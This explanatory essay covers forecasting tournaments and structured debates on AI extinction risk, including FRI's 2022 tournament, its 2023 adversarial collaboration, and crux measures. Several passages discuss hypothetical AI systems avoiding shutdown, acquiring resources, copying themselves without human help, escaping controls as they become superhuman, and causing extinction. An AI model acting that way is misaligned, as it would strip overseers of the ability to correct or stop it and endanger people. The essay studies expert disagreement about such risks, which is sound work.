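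Much of the debate was about whether AI could plausibly kill so many people. Skeptical participants argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to pursue them, and that humans would defend themselves. They also doubted that anyone would give an AI control of nuclear weapons. More worried participants pointed to engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. They expected people to give AI control of critical systems for the sake of efficiency.

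The argument about remote places applies mainly to extinction. If it were the main source of disagreement, the two groups would have similar estimates for catastrophe and very different ones for extinction. But the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about whether anyone would survive it.

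Timelines explain only part of the gap. The experts expected AI to have a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the superforecasters expected this by 2060. They disagreed much more about what such AI would do to the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

A survey after the tournament tested the role of timelines more directly. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high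 when both groups assumed the same arrival date. When participants instead assumed economic growth of more than 15% in a year by 2070, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so agreeing on AI's economic impact narrowed the ratio more than agreeing on AGI did. Only 23 experts answered, so the difference between their 6% and 3% may be partly noise.

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight, but they were closer on what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various risks, both gave AI the largest share, so both evidently thought it deserved more attention than it was getting. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they were asked, after the tournament, to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

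### How far anyone moved

In the version of the results published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This conclusion applies to the two camps, not to individuals, and even the camps are hard to compare because about half of the experts left. If those who left were more or less open to persuasion than those who stayed, the final medians would misrepresent how persuasive the discussion was.

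FRI couldn't even measure whether the groups had converged on the shorter-run questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants had so many of these to answer that too few gave both an early and a late forecast on the same one. He calls this a flaw in the project.

Some participants have described small successes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, met someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on causation, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had other, similar doubts that they never discussed. Resolving one doubt about whether powerful AI is possible may do little to change someone's estimate of extinction risk if several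 others remain.

### The people who predicted others best

In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The top fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. The top superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1.82%, and the top experts put it at 3%.

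If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar claims no more than that, since nobody will know for decades who was right. The top fifth of the AI experts is only five people. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know their friends' opinions.

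People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and makes this mistake will predict that both groups' medians are near 20%, and miss each by at least 17 percentage points. Someone at 0.5% who makes the same mistake will miss by no more than 2.5 points. The second person scores better whether the real risk is 0.5% or 20%, because the score depends on how close the predictions are to the groups' medians.

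Karger and colleagues found something like this in the tournament, where the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This error may be a sign of poor judgment in general, but it isn't direct evidence that they misjudged AI.

### Why months of discussion changed so little

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered whether the rewards led forecasters to give low probabilities of extinction, since no one could collect a prize after it happened. He doubts that this had much effect, because most of the money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments and predictions of smaller events that might lead to a disaster.

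He is probably right that the rewards didn't lower the estimates, but they may still have been too weak to bring the two sides' estimates closer. Participants could win a prize for persuading others, but no prize depended on whether they changed their own minds about 2100. Karger and colleagues also attribute the continued disagreement to people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their views when a question won't be settled soon.

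The choice of experts may also help explain the disagreement. Many more of them than of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, and they had agreed to spend months on an unusual project outside their normal work. People who do that may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. This could explain why the experts started with higher estimates, but it explains less about why they kept them. To explain that, we would also have to suppose that they arrived with different assumptions about the world, which the discussion never addressed.

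The briefing materials may also have influenced the estimates. A commenter under Hadshar's post counted seven earlier forecasts in the materials on AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts were reluctant to stray far from that number. The materials mentioned a 10% estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. A participant who had put the chance of extinction at 22% thought that others had treated Ord's estimate as the most extreme position a reasonable person could hold. The materials might therefore have pulled some estimates up and held others down. Both groups had access to them, so they can account for the gap only if one group was more easily influenced.

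It is harder to argue that the participants were incompetent. Alexander points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on questions with plenty of historical data, such as those about global warming. Karger notes that both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. If experts exaggerated every danger, they should have exaggerated that one. The groups disagreed about events without precedent, such as a global nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups on the questions that have resolved, so their records don't settle the matter either.

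Different starting points would produce this pattern. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the latest in a long series of disappointments, and that skeptics compared AI with the internet, which had affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted. He thought AI had gone from overhyped to underhyped, but admits he was unprepared to explain why. He had spent so much time among people who agreed with him that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could disagree.

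McCluskey mainly complained that the discussion was spread across too many questions. The organizers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more. He would have preferred to discuss a few that divided people, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

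Other participants were harsher. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Someone else had apparently forecast that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Some participants also blamed fatigue, because they had already been working for months when superforecasters and experts met. But one participant thought that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

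These stories come from a few people who chose to comment, and a handful of absurd answers would barely change a median of 88 forecasts. The stories cast more doubt on the tournament as a test of persuasion. If most members of a team said nothing and none could explain the technology, the result shows little about how much a good argument can change people's minds.

Alexander makes a similar criticism. He thinks many participants were new to the arguments about AI and didn't have enough time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The forecasts closed before the release of ChatGPT, but he doubts that this matters much, because most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed about what would follow. FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

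The tournament did change Alexander's own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 33% to between 20% and 25%, because so many experts and superforecasters gave lower figures. He says McCluskey's account did most to stop him from lowering it further. The participants' credentials had tempted him to defer to them, but their reported arguments impressed him much less.

The organizers accept some of these criticisms. Morris writes that many of the short-run questions failed to separate the two sides. If worried and unworried people expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show who is right about 2100. FRI also wanted to know whether the tournament's methods had caused the stalemate, so it planned debates in which each side had to show it understood the other's arguments before replying to them.

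Karger is less convinced that too little engagement was the cause. He told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say people should have engaged more, and he wants to know how much would be enough. In FRI's 2023 debate, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the two sides still hardly converged. He sees no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

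## Eight weeks of structured debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether closer engagement would change minds when the tournament had not. It paid 22 people with opposing views to spend eight weeks debating one central question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

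The format is an adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced. He wanted scholars who disagreed to design tests together instead of attacking each other's papers. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, each side first shows that it can present the other's view without caricature. Then both agree in advance on the data that would move each of them toward the other. The agreement has to come first because someone who has already seen the result can usually find a reason why it doesn't count. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, proposed going further by having rival schools of thought stake their reputations on negotiated bets, with scorecards to encourage the losers to honor them.

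Adversarial collaboration seldom produces a clear winner, even among scientists. One scholar quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. Scientists can often run the experiment they agree on, but no experiment can test forecasts for 2100, so FRI's participants had to look for events due by 2030 that might stand in for one.

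### Who took part and what they did

FRI chose 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. For the concerned group, FRI looked for 11 people it expected to give estimates above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several people in this group also had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

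The study counted an event as a catastrophe only if humanity went extinct, or if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if civilization later recovered.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before the debate, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

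Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Participants and researchers proposed around 250 questions. FRI selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

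The additional reading and expert sessions were for the skeptics, so they had a better chance of being persuaded than the concerned group did, but the concerned group changed its views more.

### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. How much convergence this represents depends on the measure:

| Gap between the groups | Start | End | Reduction |
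|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, log odds (base 10) | 2.52 | 2.32 | 8% |
| Averages, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Averages, log odds (base 10) | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2% |

The concerned group accounts for nearly all of the narrowing between the medians when it is measured in percentage points. The skeptics' share is almost two-fifths in log odds, because the rise in their median from 0.10% to 0.12% increased the odds by a fifth.

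The averages are less encouraging, because the skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The skeptic who started at 3%, the highest forecast in the group, finished at 2% or below, and that drop alone is enough to explain the lower average. At the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups came close but did not overlap.

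In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited policymakers' and the public's response to AI risk, a response that had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and one gave no reason.

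The debate may have contributed to the three changes in the policy group, along with outside events. The third participant, who went from 21% to 18%, attributed the change to thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in the original estimate. Being paid to think about AI risk for two months may well have prompted that. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so nobody can say how far the forecasts would have moved without the debate.

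These three became less worried after GPT-4 because they were watching how society reacted as well as how fast AI was progressing. Someone who thought only about timelines might have expected GPT-4 to make worried people more worried, since it was a sign of rapid progress.

### Whether each side understood the other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, starting with the possibility that the two sides had not understood each other. After the project, the researchers asked participants to name the three best arguments on each side. They compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those the other side gave for it.

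The two groups summarized each side's case in similar ways. Both said skeptics argue that many things would have to go wrong for extinction to happen, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people could probably keep AI under control. Both said the concerned forecasters argue that progress is fast, that aligning AI with human aims is an unsolved problem, and that competition makes developers careless. They also agreed that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off might help a system achieve almost any aim, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

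The concerned group's own list included the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' version of the concerned case left this claim out, as a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed. The skeptics put much more weight than the concerned group did on the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. A skeptic can accept that argument completely and still forecast 0.1%. Accepting the omitted claim would require a higher forecast, because disaster would then be the default and a forecaster would have to explain how people avoid it.

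Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with their opponents, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some people complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Summarizing an argument is also easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing. Still, given this result, simple ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

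### What the groups expected by 2030 and by 3023

The groups also expected different things in the next few years, but this second explanation accounted for little of their disagreement about 2100. Participants estimated the risk assuming that particular events would happen by 2030, and the answer to one of the best of these questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. They never made forecasts that assumed several events together, so a combination might explain more.

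Differences over the longer run explained much more. FRI asked about a broad set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These were the median forecasts that at least one would happen:

| Period | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
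| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' separate figures add up to about 40% because medians need not sum to the median of the total.)

Over a thousand years, the groups were only ten percentage points apart. This agreement is real, but it depends on both including milder disasters and extending the deadline past 2100. Including milder disasters while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the medians from 167 to less than 5, but widens the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The totals come close only over the longer period, because the skeptics expect most of the disasters after 2100.

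The groups' disagreement varied by type of disaster. The median chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the skeptics and 12% in the concerned group. But the skeptics' median was higher for a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. Some skeptics found even a 1% risk of catastrophe alarming, and one thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%.

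As in the 2022 tournament, most of the disagreement remained when the question covered disasters with more survivors. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned forecasters. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so the possibility of survivors does affect their forecasts.

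Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". FRI counted humans as displaced only if AI's power over them equaled or exceeded the power that humans held over other species in 2023.

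Skeptics explained in writing and in three follow-up calls why they expected such a long delay. Even an AI that could do 95% of cognitive work might leave many important tasks to people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. Physical skills might take longer to develop than mental ones, and AI would need them to control resources. Society might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that AI could act through people or computer systems without robot bodies, and that human-level AI would speed up the research needed to surpass humans.

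The groups also disagreed about the goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that an enormous range of goals is possible and that few of them require killing everyone. One observed that humanity has never tried to hunt down every cockroach. The concerned group answered that an AI could cause extinction as a side effect of using up the resources people need. The cockroach example is a good reply to the claim that an AI would set out to exterminate people, but a weaker reply to this argument, because people have driven other species extinct without meaning to.

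### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth explanation was that the groups' disagreement about AI was part of a broader difference in worldview. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

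This explanation fits the evidence better than misunderstanding does, but "worldview" can make a disagreement sound more fixed than it is. One concerned participant lowered a forecast after learning more about those same extinctions, so a fact could still shift a starting point. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies such disagreements more precisely, by whether their premises are definitional, factual, causal or moral. Under that scheme, the dispute over whether the fate of the mammoths is relevant to AI is mainly causal. The skeptics' remarks about policy suggest that moral premises mattered much less.

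A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary doubted that the groups differed in their general trust of theoretical arguments. The commenter thought the concerned participants might rely on long arguments only when the subject is AI, perhaps making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen and can't just point to the record. FRI also considers it an open question whether the same people would differ in this way in other debates.

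The first commenter took the failure to persuade the skeptics as evidence against the concerned case. The commenter argued that if a long argument can't move intelligent people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general rule that such arguments about the future are wrong. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since their work would matter enormously if they were right. That is a fair reason to discount the concerned side's confidence. But FRI had picked the skeptics because they still gave low estimates in the 2022 tournament, after months of discussion. That the same case failed to convince them again is weaker evidence against it than if it had failed to convince people hearing it for the first time.

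### How far the result can be generalized

The study can show only a limited amount about persuasion in general because FRI recruited from the two ends of the range of risk forecasts, where people are likely to have firm views and to have heard the other side before. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and has read little about it might respond differently to eight weeks of debate. With 11 people in each group, each median is a single person's forecast, so one participant's change of mind can account for much of a group's apparent movement.

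Open Philanthropy paid for the research, suggested concerned participants, recommended reading for the skeptics and provided one of the experts who answered their questions. This probably gave the skeptics a strong version of the concerned case, so poor advocacy is a less likely explanation for their resistance. It also meant that the concerned group came largely from a network already worried about AI.

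The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often than the concerned participants, and suggested that the skeptics might be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. These are only guesses because the groups were so small, and busy researchers may have had less time than experienced forecasters.

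FRI has asked whether smaller groups, longer projects or in-person meetings would do better. They might, but the study gives little reason to expect that more explanation alone would be enough. After eight weeks, participants could already explain each other's positions but still disagreed about which historical facts were relevant to AI.

### A joint statement by two rival camps

A less formal attempt at the same task began in July 2025, at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Some participants had written opposing accounts of the future that April. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The participants looked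 for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) then described the two camps' shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Its five named authors were Kapoor and Narayanan from one camp and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* from the other. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft, which they revised until it represented their views.

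Much of the agreement depends on a distinction between ordinary AI and "strong AGI", which the authors define as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that until such systems exist, AI will behave like a normal technology. They expect that when it automates one task, people will move to others, and the remaining tasks will limit the overall pace. They also agree that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all.

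They all thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, though *AI 2027* only barely agreed with this.

They also agree on some questions of policy. They all think that making AI act in line with human values is an unsolved problem, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

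The remaining disputes are about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, and expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides can draw different conclusions from the same test score because they disagree about how much it indicates about an AI's usefulness outside the test.

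They also differ on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that controls other than alignment will help manage advanced systems. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. So two people can support the same audits today but disagree about whether audits would help at all in the situation that worries one of them most.

The statement gives no estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe from before and after the discussions, so it does not measure persuasion. The *AI 2027* authors had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years since April, but they attributed this to events and improvements to their forecasting model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not presented their position as one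 end of a scale on which everyone could meet halfway.

The statement contains something close to the advance commitment that adversarial collaboration calls for. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, their view will have failed or ceased to be useful. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not that AI companies will automate AI research and achieve superintelligence in that period. By about 2035, there should be evidence against at least one side's view. Finding an earlier test runs into the same problem as the 2022 tournament, where many of the short-run questions did not separate the two sides. Both groups say they are working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures earlier.

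## Finding the questions whose answers would change minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the matter in dispute. The participants in the 2023 debate looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure that considered how likely each answer was, as well as how much it would change someone's estimate. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave such events only about a 0.25% chance, so the answer to this question probably won't change skeptics' minds. A question about an event that everyone expects is no better, because people's estimates already take the event into account.

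### How much an answer would move one person

For each candidate, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their estimate of the risk if it did. The researchers then calculated the estimate each participant should hold if it did not happen, using the rule that today's estimate must equal the weighted average of possible later ones. The value of information (VOI) of a crux C is:

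VOI = P(C) × KL(if C happens) + P(not C) × KL(if C does not happen)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If a person's estimate moves from p to q, it equals:

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much the person can expect their logarithmic score to improve by reporting q instead of p, if q is right. It is zero when the estimate does not change. FRI calculates its figures with base-10 logarithms.

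No crux can be worth more than the word of an oracle who knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The VOI of that answer is −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p), known as the entropy of the forecast, which measures how uncertain the person is. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure what the oracle will say. To compare people with such different starting points, Rosenberg and colleagues divide each VOI by this maximum and call the result "percent of maximum". They give an example with two people:

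| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| KL if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| KL if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned person sees a 20% chance of very good news, and the skeptic sees the same chance of bad news. The concerned person's crux has more than five times the value of information (VOI) of the skeptic's. But the skeptic has much less uncertainty to begin with, and the skeptic's crux settles a larger share of it.

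An answer reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular answer can increase it. If the good news never comes, the concerned person's estimate rises from 25% to 29.7%, and because that is closer to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.244 to 0.264. If the good news does come, the entropy falls to 0.101. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.232, about 5.2% below the starting point.

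The example matches a real result. Each participant's best crux had a median value of 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of about three dozen scores per person will also pick some careless answers that happened to score well.

### Whether an answer would bring two people together

A crux can move two people a long way without bringing them closer. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected effect on their disagreement. If their estimates are a and b, FRI defines the disagreement D as the KL from a to b plus the KL from b to a, which simplifies to:

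D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

So D is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds. The VOD is the amount by which D should fall:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if C does not happen]

A question is a convergent crux if the result is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. The two people usually also disagree about P(C), so FRI uses the midpoint of their log odds.

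In FRI's illustration, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 1%, but he would agree with Alice's 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it did not, because Bob would then lower his risk estimate to 0.4%. If the chance of AGI is 50%, the midpoint of their forecasts, their disagreement would shrink by about 40% on average. But neither of them believes the 50% figure, so Alice is almost certain that they will end up agreeing and Bob is almost certain that they won't.

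Alice and Bob have a good crux because their forecasts about AGI differ so much. If two people give an event the same probability and follow the averaging rule, learning whether it happened can't be expected to bring them closer. Each person's average future estimate equals their present one, so on average the gap between them will be at least as large as it is today. A convergent crux therefore has to be an event to which the two people give different probabilities.

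### The best shared crux

The strongest convergent crux in the debate was whether METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI could copy itself without human help, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. For 49 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux resolving by 2030. The runner-up, whether AI would create and deploy new AI software by itself, was best for only seven.

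FRI illustrates the effect with two participants to whom it gives the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, so the midpoint in log odds is about 22%. With that weight, the VOD is 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points. (Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.66, because D is not measured in points.)

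Even this small gain depends on whose forecast about the evaluators is right. The average gap after the answer will be 22.7 points, the same as now, if Yael's 31.5% is correct, and 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is correct. An alarming result would push the two further apart in percentage points, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from the case in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

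Still, either answer would change someone's estimate. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI seeking power but would respect a real demonstration as evidence. The median skeptic gave it only a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The concerned group expected such abilities to appear sooner, so years of progress without them would be reassuring, and the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 22.78%.

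Participants disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. One skeptic noted that an AI might barely have the three abilities, might never use them outside a test, and might prompt people to build better safeguards. Some concerned participants would worry more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because the evaluators had caught the problem in time. So the same result could push two people's views further apart, as with the doctors and the cholesterol test.

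The researchers also calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group were right about the probability of each event. On that assumption, the median skeptic's VOI for the METR question rose more than a hundredfold. Neither group expected the finding, but the concerned group thought it much more likely than the skeptics did, which makes the question a good one to bet on.

### What each group wanted to know

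The two groups had little else in common. The table gives the median percent of maximum VOI for some of the events participants considered, all with deadlines in or around 2030.

| Event | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
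| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0% | 0.29% |
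| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

Skeptics had argued that killing everyone would be very hard, so they wanted to know about lethal technology. They also wanted to know whether an AI would swing an election by itself, or whether developers would have to shut down a costly system that was seeking power. The concerned group cared more about alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median skeptic's estimate.

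Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not just conformity, since a respected colleague who changes position has presumably learned something. But such a crux doesn't show what the colleague would have learned. If superforecasters are all waiting for the median superforecaster to move, the median won't move until some of them respond to something else.

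The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. FRI's example is Riley, whose estimate was 30% and would drop to 15% if the researchers halved theirs, or rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate was one in a billion, would not change hers in either case. Both thought the researchers probably would not halve their estimates, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire does not. One skeptic explained that these researchers think very differently from him and have already failed to convince him, so a change in their views might not sway him.

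The question about economic growth did badly because many participants couldn't see what the answer implied about the risk. Some also pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s. A later question, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, was more informative to the concerned group than any crux for 2030, but it would still move the camps' views further apart. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no effect. Those who expected a lower risk reasoned that AI has to be fairly controllable to be that useful.

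Several other popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US government would require tests of AI before release. AI's skill at coding had no value to the median skeptic and 0.48% of the maximum value to the median concerned participant. People who already expect AI to become very capable learn little about its danger from seeing it become so.

The exact rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the participants, much of the skeptics' ranking turned out to be noise. The skeptics' question about superforecasters held up better, ranking above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.

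### Conditional trees

FRI also tried to find cruxes through interviews. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branching point is an event that may or may not happen, and each branch leads to a new estimate of how likely the final outcome is. In this project, the outcome was human extinction from AI by 2100.

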